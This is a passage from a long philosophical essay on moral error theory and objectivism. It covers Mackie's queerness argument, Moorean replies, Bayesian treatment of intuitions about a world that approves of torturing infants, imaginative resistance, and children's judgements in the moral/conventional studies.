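Not every false belief has this effect. People who thought water was an element were still talking about water, and they were right that it puts out fires. Joyce suggests two ways to tell these cases apart. One is to ask whether we would translate a foreign word as "witch" if its users had no notion of magic. The other is to ask whether talk about witches would still serve its purpose without the magic. It wouldn't, whereas people can keep track of where things have moved without believing in absolute motion.

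Applied to morality, the recipe gives this argument:

1. Calling an act wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want.
2. This implication is as essential to wrongness as magic is to witches.
3. Nobody has reasons of that kind.
4. So no act is wrong.

Lines 1 and 2 make up the theory's conceptual premise, and line 3 is its metaphysical premise. Philosophers call reasons that bind people whatever they want "categorical". Error theorists don't object to rules that apply whatever people want but rest on convention. The rules of chess forbid you to move a rook diagonally even if you want to, but you can stop playing. Line 1 is attractive because a torturer can't escape blame by declining to take part in morality.

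Harman could accept most of line 3, since he thinks the Martians have no reason to spare us. He would reject line 2, because he compares wrongness to motion, which people still believed in after discovering that it was relative. He and Joyce can therefore agree about which reasons people have but disagree about whether what remains should still be called "wrong".

In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Jonas Olson defends the conceptual premise by arguing that we try to convince opponents even when we think they share none of our basic values. This would make little sense if each side were only describing its own standards. The philosopher Stephen Finlay had already objected that we rarely meet such opponents. Olson answers with examples such as conservatives and feminists, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this weak because these groups probably share enough values to have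 something to discuss.

Olson also has a better argument. If moral claims were always relative to a standard, a committed utilitarian who said "utilitarianism is the correct moral standard" would mean only that utilitarianism is correct by utilitarian standards. That is a tautology, but people who make the claim don't think so. The reviewer replies that they may have their own deepest values in mind without knowing exactly what those values are, so they could discover that utilitarianism fits them. This makes the claim informative, but it still turns a question about what is right into a question about the speaker.

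### Mackie's queerness and its successors

J. L. Mackie's case for the metaphysical premise is known as the argument from queerness. In a passage that the teaching site Philosophy A Level quotes, he wrote that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that we would need an equally unusual faculty to detect them. We know how people find out the shape or height of a thing. It is much less clear how they could find out that an act has a property which demands that they not do it, whatever their desires. (Mackie's own position is in dispute. Berker, in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind.)

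Olson separates four complaints in Mackie's argument and keeps one of them:

- Moral properties depend on other properties, so that two acts can't differ in wrongness without differing in some other way. Olson thinks this is suspicious only if we accept a controversial general principle that distinct properties are never necessarily connected.
- We could not learn moral facts by observation. This applies to much of philosophy as well, including the claim that abstract objects don't exist.
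- Knowing a moral fact would guarantee some motivation to act on it. Olson doubts that moral facts would have to do this.
- Moral facts would *count in favour* of acts, and their doing so would not consist in the acts' satisfying anyone's desires, complying with a norm or fulfilling a role. This is the complaint that Olson accepts.

The error theorist's remaining complaint can be hard to appreciate, because we talk about reasons constantly. Suppose a man enjoys torturing infants and nothing he cares about counts against it. The infant's agony is a fact about the infant's nervous system and experience. Objectivists usually add that this fact gives the man a reason to stop. The error theorist asks what having that reason consists in, since it makes no difference to the agony, the man's desires or any rule he accepts.

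Olson does not think that strangeness alone refutes anything. His argument also has to explain, largely by evolution, why people have moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. If all our moral thinking can be explained this way, he concludes, it is more plausible on balance that there are no moral facts. The reviewer points out that Olson lets objectivists reasonably deny that irreducible reasons are queer. His case then seems to rest entirely on the preference for a simpler theory, which is a respectable argument but a much less dramatic one than Mackie's.

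François Jaquet gives another argument for line 3, one that doesn't depend on queerness, in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023). He argues that you have a reason to do something if and only if a version of you who knew all the facts and reasoned flawlessly would advise you to do it. This adviser's recommendations depend on what you want, so your reasons do too. It would be odd to ask, "A fully informed and perfectly rational version of me would advise this, but so what?" Objectivists can agree that the question is odd, but they may insist that a flawless reasoner would notice the reason to spare the infant, whatever else that reasoner wanted. The argument therefore relies on a view of rationality that objectivists need not share.

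Streumer goes further and argues for an error theory about *all* normative judgements, including judgements about what we have reason to believe. *Error Theory, Unbelievability, and the Normative Objection* (Bruno 2020) summarises his reasoning. If there were normative properties, they would be both identical and not identical to descriptive properties (those we could pick out in non-normative language), so there are no normative properties.

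Streumer's argument for the first of these claims starts from the idea that acts can't differ in wrongness without differing in some descriptive way. Some description, perhaps an enormously long one, would then fit every possible wrong act and nothing else. If properties that necessarily go together are always the same property, wrongness is the property that this description picks out. Streumer argues against identifying wrongness with a descriptive property on the grounds that, as Dines explains, nobody can say what would make a word like "wrong" stand for one descriptive property instead of another. Both arguments can be disputed. Against the first, a polygon with three angles necessarily has three sides, and vice versa, yet many people would say that having three angles and having three sides are different features.

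An objectivist could also give up line 1 for some moral claims. In *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, Townend (2020) defends the view that things really are good or bad but that these facts involve no special reasons or duties. On this view, it is a moral truth that the infant's agony is bad, whatever anyone thinks of it. But the view also implies that nothing is right or wrong, so it agrees with the nihilist that the torture is not wrong, while rejecting nihilism about good and bad.

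### Why approval makes no difference

The error theorist's argument doesn't depend on approval, so a change in approval can't change the verdict. On this view, the torture is not wrong in the actual world or in W, the imagined world where everyone approves of it, because nobody in either world has a categorical reason to refrain.

Townend argues that if no moral claim is true, none could have been true. If an act is wrong, an act performed in exactly the same circumstances would be wrong in any possible world. Error theorists who accept this can't hold that our world merely happens to lack wrongness, as it happens to lack unicorns.

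The nihilist's denial of W therefore doesn't depend on the imagined majority. To challenge nihilism, we have to defend the simpler claim that torturing infants for fun is wrong now.

### "Not wrong" and "permissible"

Some critics think that the error theorist's denial doesn't even make sense. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, set out the problem with the example of lying, and it takes the same form for torture:

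1. According to the error theory, "torturing infants is impermissible" is false.
2. If so, torturing infants is not impermissible.
3. Every act is either permissible or impermissible.
4. So torturing infants is permissible.

But being permissible is a moral property, and error theorists say that nothing has moral properties. They would have to call line 4 both true and false.

Olson, Pigden and Streumer all reject line 3. They also explain why people find it so natural to go from "not wrong" to "permissible". They attribute it to conversational implicature, which is what a remark suggests beyond what its words mean. If I say that some of the guests have left, you will assume that others are still here, but I can cancel that suggestion without contradicting myself by adding "in fact, they all have". Calling an act "not wrong" similarly suggests that it is permissible, because we normally assume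 that every act is either wrong or permissible. An error theorist can cancel this suggestion by adding that the act is not permissible either.

To show that this explanation is not merely convenient, Streumer and Wodak imagine a community that classifies every object as either spiritually pure or spiritually impure. We don't think any house is spiritually impure, but that doesn't commit us to thinking that all houses are spiritually pure. The community may treat "everything is pure or impure" as a truth of logic, but in doing so it assumes that spiritual purity exists. Ordinary words follow the same pattern. A stone is neither mortal nor immortal, and the number 157 is neither permissible nor forbidden.

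Christine Tiefensee and Gregory Wheeler argue that the comparison fails, while Streumer and Wodak (2023), in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*, argue that it succeeds. Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, thinks that error theorists can keep line 3 if they distinguish two kinds of permission. Killing in self-defence is permissible in a *strong* sense, because something justifies what would normally be forbidden. Pouring a cup of coffee is permissible in a *weak* sense, because there is no reason against it. Error theorists can accept that torture is weakly permissible, since this only restates their view that no moral reason counts against it, but deny that anything justifies it.

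Hamer's version is easier to defend against logical objections, but it sounds worse, because an error theorist who uses it has to agree that torturing infants is permissible in one sense and then explain that this does not license anyone to do it. Hamer adds that every act is also impermissible in a corresponding weak sense, because nothing justifies it. The choice between these replies seems to be mostly about how to use "permissible", and the theory is consistent either way.

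These replies make nihilism sound less monstrous, but it is still hard to accept. In *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, Cowie (2023) grants that the claim "it is not true that the Holocaust was morally problematic" is troubling, even though it does not imply approval.

### The Moorean argument

The Cambridge philosopher Renford Bambrough tried to refute moral scepticism with one example. A child is about to have an operation that would be agonising without an anaesthetic. We know that the child should be given one, so we know at least one moral truth.

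Bambrough modelled this on G. E. Moore, who answered philosophers' doubts about the external world by holding up his hands and saying "Here is a hand, and here is another." Later philosophers have chosen more lurid examples. An article in the Boston Review uses boiling babies for fun. Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, uses burning someone alive for the reading light:

1. It is wrong, other things being equal, to burn someone alive for the reading light it provides.
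2. If so, there is at least one moral truth.
3. If there is at least one moral truth, the error theory is false.
4. So the error theory is false.

Error theorists can hardly fault the logic, and only line 1 is open to serious dispute. They object that line 1 begs the question, because only someone who had already rejected their theory would accept it. Sampson replies that the point of a Moorean argument is to compare premises. Every chain of argument has to start from claims supported only by their own plausibility. The error theorist starts from abstract claims about reasons or properties and the Moorean from a claim about burning people, so we should ask which starting point is more credible.

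Sampson points out that we already treat Zeno's argument against motion this way. Zeno argued that anything that moves would have to complete infinitely many tasks, and that nothing can do this. Most of us can't say which premise is false, but we are right to be more confident that cars move than that both premises are true.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose that someone reads the error theorist's argument about wrongness and is 0.9 confident in each of its three premises. Each premise has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than 0.3. The reader must therefore be at least 0.7 confident that all three are true. (If the premises were independent, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.)

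Together the premises entail that the torture is not wrong. A set of claims can't be more probable than something it entails, so a reader who is at least 0.7 confident in the three premises together should be at least 0.7 confident that the torture is not wrong. But if the reader is also 0.99 sure that it *is* wrong, they can be at most 0.01 confident that it is not wrong, and so at most 0.01 confident in the premises together. These levels of confidence are inconsistent.

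| What the reader refuses to change | What has to change |
|---|---|
| 0.99 confidence that the torture is wrong | Confidence in the three premises must average 0.67 or less |
| 0.9 confidence in each premise | Confidence that the torture is wrong must fall to 0.3 or less |

The figure of 0.67 comes from adding the probabilities that each premise is false. For the three premises to have a joint probability of 0.01, these must total at least 0.99, or an average of 0.33 each. Someone can therefore think each premise more likely true than false and still be almost certain that at least one is false. Premises with a probability of 0.67 each have a joint probability this low only if they are almost never false together. If they were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 0.22.

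The arithmetic doesn't settle which row to choose or which premise a Moorean should doubt. A relativist will doubt line 2 and say that wrongness doesn't require categorical reasons. Someone persuaded by Enoch's tests may want to keep lines 1 and 2, although the tests directly support only the weaker claim that moral judgements aim at stance-independent truth. If that person is 0.9 confident in each of these lines, the probability of line 3 can be at most 0.21. So being sure that torture is wrong counts against nihilism, but it supports objectivism only when combined with an argument about what wrongness involves.

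Error theorists can fairly object that this method would have protected many false beliefs. A member of the community that believes in spiritual purity might be 0.99 sure that a certain house is impure, and could use the same arithmetic to dismiss any argument that spiritual impurity doesn't exist. Sampson answers that Moorean arguments rely on how confident we *ought* to be, not on how confident we are. This is right, but it means that Mooreans have to defend the 0.99 by explaining why our confidence about torture is better justified than the other community's confidence about the house.

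Error theorists have tried to explain why claims about torture would seem credible even if they were false. Olson appeals to evolution. Wouter Kalf suggests that people are biased towards familiar and comforting views. Sampson thinks that evidence about errors in our reasoning counts even more heavily against the error theorists' own arguments. His reply is plausible at least against Kalf's suggestion, since long chains of abstract reasoning have often misled philosophers, as Zeno's did. Cowie, who wants to defend the error theory, reports that he has never met anyone troubled by its verdict on the Holocaust who stopped being troubled after hearing where the belief that it was wrong came from.

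Cowie's own defence is that every theory on which some moral claims are true also has moral implications that are hard to believe. In trolley problems, people judge that one may divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but may not push a large man in front of it to save the five. Cowie argues that any principle that fits all such verdicts will rely on distinctions that don't seem to matter morally, while any principle that avoids these distinctions will conflict with some of the verdicts. If Cowie is right, the error theory's implications are only somewhat harder to believe than its rivals', and its simpler metaphysics might make up for the difference.

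Kahn, in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, replies that these drawbacks differ greatly in size. Ordinary moral judgement offers little guidance on elaborate trolley cases but a great deal on the Holocaust. Kahn also distinguishes between having an intuition that a distinction is irrelevant and having no intuition about it. We probably have no intuitions about the technical distinctions in the trolley literature, so accepting them is not a serious drawback. Kahn has the better argument, because an objectivist who gives up a firm opinion about one trolley case still believes that torturing infants is wrong, while an error theorist has to give up both.

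### Companions in guilt

Some objectivists argue that line 3 would rule out much more than morality. Suppose a man wants the Earth to be flat. Photographs from space still seem to give him a reason to believe it is round, and this reason doesn't depend on what he wants. If there are no categorical reasons, he has no such reason, and nobody has a categorical reason to believe the error theory either. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument because it defends moral reasons by pointing out that reasons for belief have the same supposed fault.

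Prudence is another possible companion, but a less troublesome one. The philosopher Guy Fletcher argues that facts about what is good for a person are just as irreducible as moral facts, and that it would be absurd to deny that some lives go better than others. Jaquet answers that error theorists can limit their objection to categorical reasons rather than reject all irreducible facts. The reason to stop smoking isn't categorical if it depends on the smoker's not wanting cancer. This narrower objection doesn't apply to prudence, but it may still apply to reasons for belief, since the evidence about the Earth seems to bear on what the man should believe whether or not he cares about the truth.

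The philosopher Matthew Bedke extends the comparison by breaking reasons into their parts. The fact that taxes fund schools counts in favour of Pam's paying hers, and the fact that jogging strengthens bones counts in favour of Jim's jogging. Taxes, schools and bones are ordinary things, so if anything is strange, it must be the relation of counting in favour, which both cases share. An error theorist can reply that this relation is harmless when it depends on what Jim wants, and strange only when it is supposed to hold regardless of what Pam wants.

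Olson distinguishes evidence from reasons for belief. A fact is evidence for a claim if it reliably indicates that the claim is true, as smoke indicates fire. This does not imply that anybody *ought* to believe anything, so there can be evidence for the error theory even if there are no categorical reasons. People who want true beliefs still have an ordinary, desire-based reason to follow the evidence. Someone's job as a philosopher may also give them a reason to do so.

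This answers the charge that the error theory defeats itself, because a theory can be true and well supported by evidence without anyone having a categorical reason to believe it. But Olson has to accept that if the man who prefers a flat Earth cares nothing for the truth and has no role that requires him to seek it, the photographs are evidence that he is mistaken but give him no reason to change his mind. Many people will find this nearly as hard to believe as the claim about torture. Even if they are right, it follows only that some categorical reasons exist, not that any of them are moral.

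Streumer accepts that his argument abolishes reasons for belief. He thinks we can't believe a theory while understanding that, if it is true, there is no reason to believe it, and he concludes that nobody, himself included, can believe his error theory. He uses this conclusion against the Moorean. A theory we can't believe will seem implausible to us whether or not it is false, so the greater plausibility of "we ought not to torture children for fun" is no reason to reject the error theory.

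Bruno grants all of this for the sake of argument and avoids the problem by considering moral properties alone. Streumer argues that normative properties would have to be both descriptive and non-descriptive, so none exist. Moral properties are a kind of normative property, so if his argument is sound, the same argument restricted to moral properties must be sound too. Its conclusion is the narrower moral error theory, which people *can* believe, as Streumer admits. Unbelievability therefore can't be used to defend the narrower theory, and the comparison with our confidence about torturing children applies to it fully. If that comparison gives us reason to reject the narrower argument, we must reject Streumer's broader one as well, even if we can't say which premise is false.

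## How much an intuition about the case proves

Mooreans and error theorists disagree about how confident we should be that torturing infants is wrong. Hardly anyone reaches that confidence by argument. The act seems wrong as soon as we think about it, and to most of us it still seems wrong when we imagine W, the world where everyone approves of it. Philosophers call this kind of seeming an intuition. If a reader has a very firm intuition about W, what is it evidence for?

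### The case for trusting how things seem

Huemer bases his intuitionism on a principle he calls Phenomenal Conservatism. As he states it in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book on intuitionism, it is reasonable, other things being equal, to assume that things are the way they appear. Appearances include what we seem to see, remember or feel, and also what seems true when we think about it. They differ from beliefs, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows: one of two equal lines still looks longer after you have measured both and no longer believe it is. An intuition is an appearance that comes from thinking about a claim and doesn't rest on inference from other beliefs. Huemer thinks this is how we know that nothing can be both entirely red and entirely green, and that it is unjust to punish people for crimes they did not commit.

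Huemer's main argument is that every inquiry starts from appearances. An argument can persuade us only if its premises seem true and seem to support its conclusion, so people who argue against trusting appearances must rely on them. In *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism* (2007), he concludes that the critics' position defeats itself, since it cannot be both true and justified. He also rejects the demand that we prove intuition reliable before trusting it. Nobody can prove that memory is reliable without relying on memory, yet we still trust it.

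This seems right but incomplete. We have to trust some appearances before checking them, but we can still have particular reasons to distrust some kinds. Fullmer, in *Moral Realists and the Problem of Moral Knowledge*, points out that Huemer answers people who demand positive reasons for trusting moral intuitions, but does not answer the more modest worry that there may be good reasons to think those intuitions unreliable.

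*That Seems Wrong* recommends the principle to teachers whose students say "how can we know?" or "it's all relative!" If an act seems wrong to a student, the student has some justification for believing that it is wrong, and the burden of proof falls on the sceptic or relativist. This is a good answer to "how can we know?" but a weaker one to "it's all relative!", because most relativists already agree that the act is wrong.

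### Reasons to discount an intuition

People have had to give up intuitions that once seemed as secure as any. Two of Huemer's own examples are that the shortest path between two points must be a straight line and that, of any two moments, one must be earlier. Physicists now think that space is curved. They also think that observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which of two distant events came first, without either being mistaken. (*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* cautiously limits the claim about straight lines to space that isn't curved.)

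The example about time suits Harman's relativism. Physicists gave up absolute simultaneity but kept the word "simultaneous", and a relativist can similarly trust the intuition that torture is wrong but doubt the intuition that its wrongness is absolute.

Huemer thinks that intuitions can be wrong, and he gives more weight to those that are stronger, more widely shared, simpler in content and less open to bias. "Torturing infants for fun is wrong" does about as well on these criteria as any claim could. The judgement about W does slightly worse, because it concerns a situation that nobody has ever been in.

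Huemer himself gives a reason for caution about such situations. Critics object that his principle would justify crazy beliefs. For example, it might just seem to someone, for no reason, that a certain walnut tree dates from April 24, 1914. In a passage that *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* quotes, he replies that our judgements about bizarre scenarios are unreliable, especially when a scenario resembles a familiar one for which the correct answer is different. W is bizarre, and torture in W resembles torture in our world. Relativists and objectivists dispute whether the correct answer is different. But this is a reason to trust our intuition about W only slightly less, since W isn't very hard to imagine. Real societies have approved of terrible things, and we only have to imagine that the approval is unanimous.

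The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong holds that a moral intuition needs independent confirmation in five circumstances: when the person is partial, when others disagree, when emotion clouds judgement, when the circumstances encourage illusions, and when the belief comes from an unreliable source. Adelstein replies in *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* that justification comes in degrees, so these circumstances should weaken an intuition and not cancel it. He adds that nobody has a personal stake in W. To deal with emotion, he replaces torture with a kind of tax fraud that leaves people worse off overall. It arouses little feeling in him, but he thinks it would be wrong even if everyone approved. This is a useful variation, though fewer people will share the intuition. (Those who call the source unreliable usually have evolution in mind, and their argument threatens the intuition about our own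 world just as much.)

### Torture and the nature of wrongness

Even a completely reliable intuition is evidence only for what it is about. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- The torture in W is wrong.
- Its being wrong does not depend on anyone's attitudes, including mine.

The first is a moral claim. Quasi-realists and some relativists accept it because they judge W by the attitudes we have here. The second is about the nature of wrongness, and only objectivists accept it in the sense they intend. Huemer defines an ethical intuition as one with evaluative content. None of his five examples, which include that enjoyment is better than suffering and that honesty is a virtue, concerns what moral truth depends on. He argues for objectivity by eliminating the alternatives.

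An objectivist may say that the second claim also seems true, as it evidently does to Adelstein. But in Clearer Thinking's *Mapping metaethics* (2023), a podcast interview, Lance Bush, a psychologist and moral anti-realist, reports finding no such feeling on introspection. Bush allows that this may be unusual, or may result from long study of the subject. If a claim's seeming true to someone justifies that person in accepting it, Adelstein may be justified in accepting the second claim while Bush is not, and neither can do much to persuade the other.

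So objectivists face a trade-off. The moral claim is very widely accepted but compatible with several theories. The claim about the nature of wrongness supports objectivism directly, but it is an abstract claim about what a familiar property depends on, and people gave up a claim of that kind about simultaneity.

The same trade-off affects Huemer's method for resolving conflicts between intuitions. He recommends the coherent set of beliefs that stays closest to the appearances, giving more weight to the more obvious ones. Nihilism does very badly by this method, because nihilists have to reject every belief that something is right, wrong, good or bad. A relativist who judges W by our standards does much better, because they can keep nearly all our moral beliefs and give up only the claim that those beliefs are true independently of attitudes.

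### Does the argument beg the question?

The objectivist's short argument includes the premise that universal approval would not make the torture permissible. Relativists may object that this premise begs the question, because anyone who accepts it has already rejected relativism.

Huemer discusses the same complaint from nihilists, that the realist begs the question, by comparing two arguments. The nihilist argues that good and bad would have to motivate every rational being, that nothing can do this, and therefore that nothing is good or bad. It follows that a nuclear war would not be bad. The realist argues that a nuclear war would be bad, so one of the nihilist's premises is false. Each argument's premises contradict the other's conclusion. If the realist begs the question, so does the nihilist, and accusing only the realist favours whoever spoke first.

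Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject a premise, so an opponent's rejection of a premise can't be a fault in the argument. An argument begs the question in the objectionable sense if the conclusion is our only reason for accepting one of the premises. An example is "The torture in W would be wrong because wrongness doesn't depend on attitudes, so wrongness doesn't depend on attitudes." If someone who has never heard of relativism thinks about the infant and judges on that basis that the torture would be wrong, they are not arguing in a circle.

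Two people can give the same answer about W without being equally entitled to use it as a premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* distinguishes having justification for a belief from basing the belief on that justification. A reader who says "still wrong" because the case strikes them that way has some evidence against relativism, but an objectivist who deduces the answer from objectivism has learned nothing from the case, even if it would have struck them the same way.

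The complaint has more force against premises closer to the theory. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* tells readers that they are moral realists if they think "it's typically wrong to torture infants for fun" is true and would be true even if nobody *else* thought so. A subjectivist could agree, because the reader would still disapprove of the torture. If the claim had to be true whatever anyone thought, including the reader, subjectivists would have to disagree. But the premise would then practically state objectivism, and it would be hard to find a reason to believe it that wasn't already a reason to believe the theory.

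### Normative entanglement

Bush thinks the usual question about torture is unfair for another reason. A realist asks, "Do you think torturing babies for fun is wrong?" If the anti-realist answers yes, the realist treats this as admitting that there are objective moral facts. If the anti-realist answers no, they sound as though they don't mind people torturing babies. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bush calls this rhetorical strategy "normative entanglement". It combines a moral question with a question about the nature of morality and allows only one answer to both.

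Stowell (2025), in *Why I don't believe in subjectivism*, finds the same confusion in the case of the Nazi who calls the Holocaust good. The confusion comes from failing to distinguish the claim that the Nazi approves of the Holocaust from the claim that anyone who doesn't approve of it is mistaken.

A neutral wording would divide the question about W into three:

1. Are you against the torture in W?
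2. Is the torture in W wrong?
3. If it is wrong, does that depend on anyone's attitudes, including your own?

| | Against it? | Wrong? | Dependent on attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subjectivist who goes by their actual attitudes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relativist who goes by the standards in W | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Nihilist | Yes | No | Does not arise |

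All four can answer yes to the opening question, assuming that they hate cruelty as much as most people do. A nihilist can hate torture, vote against it and physically prevent it. After saying so, the nihilist can answer no to the second question with less risk that anyone will hear it as approval. The third question brings out the disagreement between the objectivist and the subjectivist, who sound alike until then. (It does not identify quasi-realists, who treat it as another moral question and answer no.)

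Bush is right that the usual wording puts unfair pressure on people, and that answering yes doesn't concede objectivism. But separating the questions doesn't remove the intuition. Someone who knows that nihilists hate torture may still find it incredible that the torture isn't *wrong*, and a relativist who goes by the standards in W still has to give an answer that most people think is false. These are real problems for nihilism and relativism that don't come from the wording.

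### Stories in which infanticide is right

Philosophers of fiction have studied a case very like the one of universal approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* discusses a sentence Kendall Walton invented for a story, according to which Giselda "did the right thing" in killing her baby, since the baby was a girl. Readers can easily imagine that Giselda and all her neighbours *believe* this, but they resist imagining that it is true, even though they readily accept talking mice and flying cars. Tamar Szabó Gendler describes the effect as a "doubling of the narrator", in which we start to take the sentence as the narrator's opinion, which we want to dispute, rather than as a fact about the story.

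An author can therefore use one sentence to make a whole fictional society approve of infanticide, but apparently can't make infanticide right in the story. Objectivists have a natural explanation. Moral facts depend on other facts, such as what happens to the baby, and the author hasn't changed those. Walton suspects that we can't imagine such dependence relations being different from how we think they are. If he is right, we can't imagine what the story of Giselda describes, just as we can't imagine a triangle with four sides.

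Gendler objects that we can sometimes go along with a story even when what it describes is impossible. She wrote one in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and she thinks readers can imagine this by attending to different parts of the story at different times. In her original account, readers of realistic fiction are *unwilling* to imagine that Giselda did right. They feel that the author is inviting them to adopt the story's way of looking at the world in real life, and they don't want to. If this is correct, their resistance is evidence about what we are prepared to take seriously, and only indirectly about the nature of wrongness.

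Research on genre gives Gendler some support. Liao and colleagues found in 2014 that changing a story's genre could change how strongly people resisted the same moral claim. Readers seem to resist less in an Aztec or Greek myth than in a realistic novel. This is awkward for the view that we cannot imagine moral principles being different. Other philosophers report that the resistance fades if we learn that girls in Giselda's town face lives of unspeakable slavery. Objectivists can answer this more easily, because the added detail changes what Giselda is sparing her daughter, much as famine changed the circumstances of the Inuit.

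According to attitude-based explanations, we resist because we bring our own feelings to the fiction. In *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, Franzén develops an idea of this kind from David Hume, arguing that our actual sentiments still determine which evaluative sentences we accept, even inside a fiction. On this view, we won't call Giselda's act right, however many characters approve, because it appals us.

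The best evidence for this explanation comes from humour. Walton notes that we also resist an author's claim that a feeble knock-knock joke is hilarious. We accept that everyone in the story laughs helplessly, but we still don't find the joke funny. Yet few people would conclude that funniness is independent of what anyone finds funny. So we can keep our own verdict when everyone in a story disagrees with it, even on a matter that plainly depends on our responses.

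Objectivists can reply that the two cases differ in whether the characters have made a *mistake*. We would probably say that people who laugh at the joke have a different sense of humour, but we wouldn't say only that people who admire Giselda have a different sense of right and wrong. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a judgement about who is mistaken, and the resistance itself no longer contributes to the argument.

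Levy (2005), in *Imaginative resistance and the moral/conventional distinction*, draws a similarly limited conclusion. Even young children think some acts would be wrong without any rule against them, and many people take this as evidence that morality is objective. Levy argues that it shows only that our moral concepts are independent of authority. If a concept applies because of more basic facts, we resist an authority who says the facts hold but the concept doesn't apply. A king can't decree that a man with no hair on his head isn't bald. But we could have drawn the boundaries of "bald" differently, or never had the concept, and Levy thinks the same may be true of moral concepts.

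### How strongly the intuition should move us

We can also treat the fact that a reader *has* the intuition as a piece of evidence, and ask how likely it would be if each theory were true. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the reader starts with even odds, 50% for objectivism and 50% for its rivals taken together, and thinks that people would have a 95% chance of having the intuition if objectivism were true. If the chance under the rivals is 80%, Bayes' theorem gives a new confidence in objectivism of

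0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

If the chance under the rivals is only 20%, the result is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

| Chance of the intuition under the rivals | Confidence in objectivism afterwards |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |

The reader is equally sure in every row that the torture is wrong. Even a vivid and widely shared intuition is weak evidence for objectivism if people would probably have it whether or not objectivism were true.

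Among the rival views, expressivism probably makes the intuition very likely, because someone who hates torture will go on hating it when they imagine a world of people who don't. Horgan and Timmons (2018) make a stronger claim in *Gripped by authority*. They argue that their own form of expressivism best accommodates our experience of moral judgements as having an authority independent of convention and of our existing desires. An error theorist who agrees with Enoch about what moral claims commit us to should also expect the intuition. A relativist who thinks that "wrong" refers to the standards of the society in question should not, because we would then expect competent speakers to say that an act everyone there approves of is not wrong.

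It therefore helps to divide the rivals. Leave nihilism aside and suppose that the reader's other 50% is split evenly between two kinds of attitude-based view:

| View | Confidence before | Chance of the intuition | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | 50% | 95% | 63% |
| Views on which we judge W by our own attitudes | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Relativism that goes by the attitudes in W | 25% | 20% | 7% |

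Most of the probability that objectivism gains comes from the form of relativism based on the attitudes in W. The other attitude-based views also gain probability, and the odds between them and objectivism barely change, from 2 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1.

Adding cases such as slavery, sex discrimination and tax fraud would strengthen the evidence for objectivism less than the number of cases suggests, because the intuitions about them are not independent. Ten independent intuitions, each with an 80% chance of occurring under the rival theories, would raise a reader's confidence in objectivism from 50% to about 85%. But whatever leads someone to say "still wrong" about infants will probably lead them to say it about slaves, whether it is insight into moral facts or a habit of judging imagined worlds by their own attitudes. Objectivists would gain more from a judgement that would be unlikely if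 a rival theory were true, such as the judgement that the people in W are mistaken in a way that depends on nobody's attitudes. Philosophers can't find out how many people make that judgement by consulting their own intuitions.

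## What children and adults say when asked

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked children whether a wrong act would still be wrong if a teacher approved of it, a question much like the one about universal approval. Most of the children answer as an objectivist would, that the act would still be wrong. Researchers began asking adults about moral objectivity much later, and the adults' answers are far more mixed.

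### Permission from a teacher

The psychologist Elliot Turiel wanted to find out how children come to understand rules. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that young children see every rule as something adults impose. On Kohlberg's account, a child under about six who calls an act wrong means little more than that people get punished for it. Turiel suspected that even small children treat moral rules differently from conventions, and he built a test from features that philosophers had proposed as marks of a moral judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it, a researcher tells a child about a familiar misdeed, such as pushing someone off a swing, and asks some version of these questions:

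- Is it wrong?
- Would it be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if the principal allowed it?
- Would it be wrong in another school or another country?
- Why is it wrong?

Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others ran many studies of this kind between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s and got very similar results. Children typically said that hitting and stealing would be wrong even without a rule, and in other places too. They usually explained this by the harm done. They thought that chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only where someone had forbidden it. Most children made this distinction by age four.

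Kohlberg was therefore mistaken about young children, but the results do not show that children are objectivists. A child who thought that hitting is wrong because people everywhere disapprove of it would also deny that one teacher could make it all right. The encyclopedia entry adds that some of these researchers, including Nucci, occasionally write as if the test could show that a moral judgement is true. Turiel designed it only to distinguish moral judgements from judgements about things like etiquette.

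### Permission from God

God's permission is a better substitute for universal approval than an adult's, because a religious child can't dismiss it as one fallible person's opinion. Nucci and Turiel interviewed religious children aged 10 to 16. According to Reinecke and Solomon's *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality* (2023), these children thought stealing would still be wrong if God commanded it. Srinivasan and colleagues later found that Hindu and Muslim children aged 9 to 15 denied that parents, priests or gods could change moral rules such as the one against hitting.

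By that age, children have had years of religious and moral teaching. Reinecke and Solomon therefore questioned younger ones, 129 American children aged 4 to 9, over video calls. Each child heard about six disagreements, which were of three kinds:

- widely shared moral views, such as that it is not okay to stomp on someone's foot really hard;
- controversial moral views, such as that it is okay to steal food for a hungry person;
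- physical facts, such as that germs are smaller than houses.

The child chose a side, then said whether God could make the opposite true and how sure they were. Reinecke and Solomon turned these answers into a score from 1 (very sure that God couldn't) to 8 (very sure that God could).

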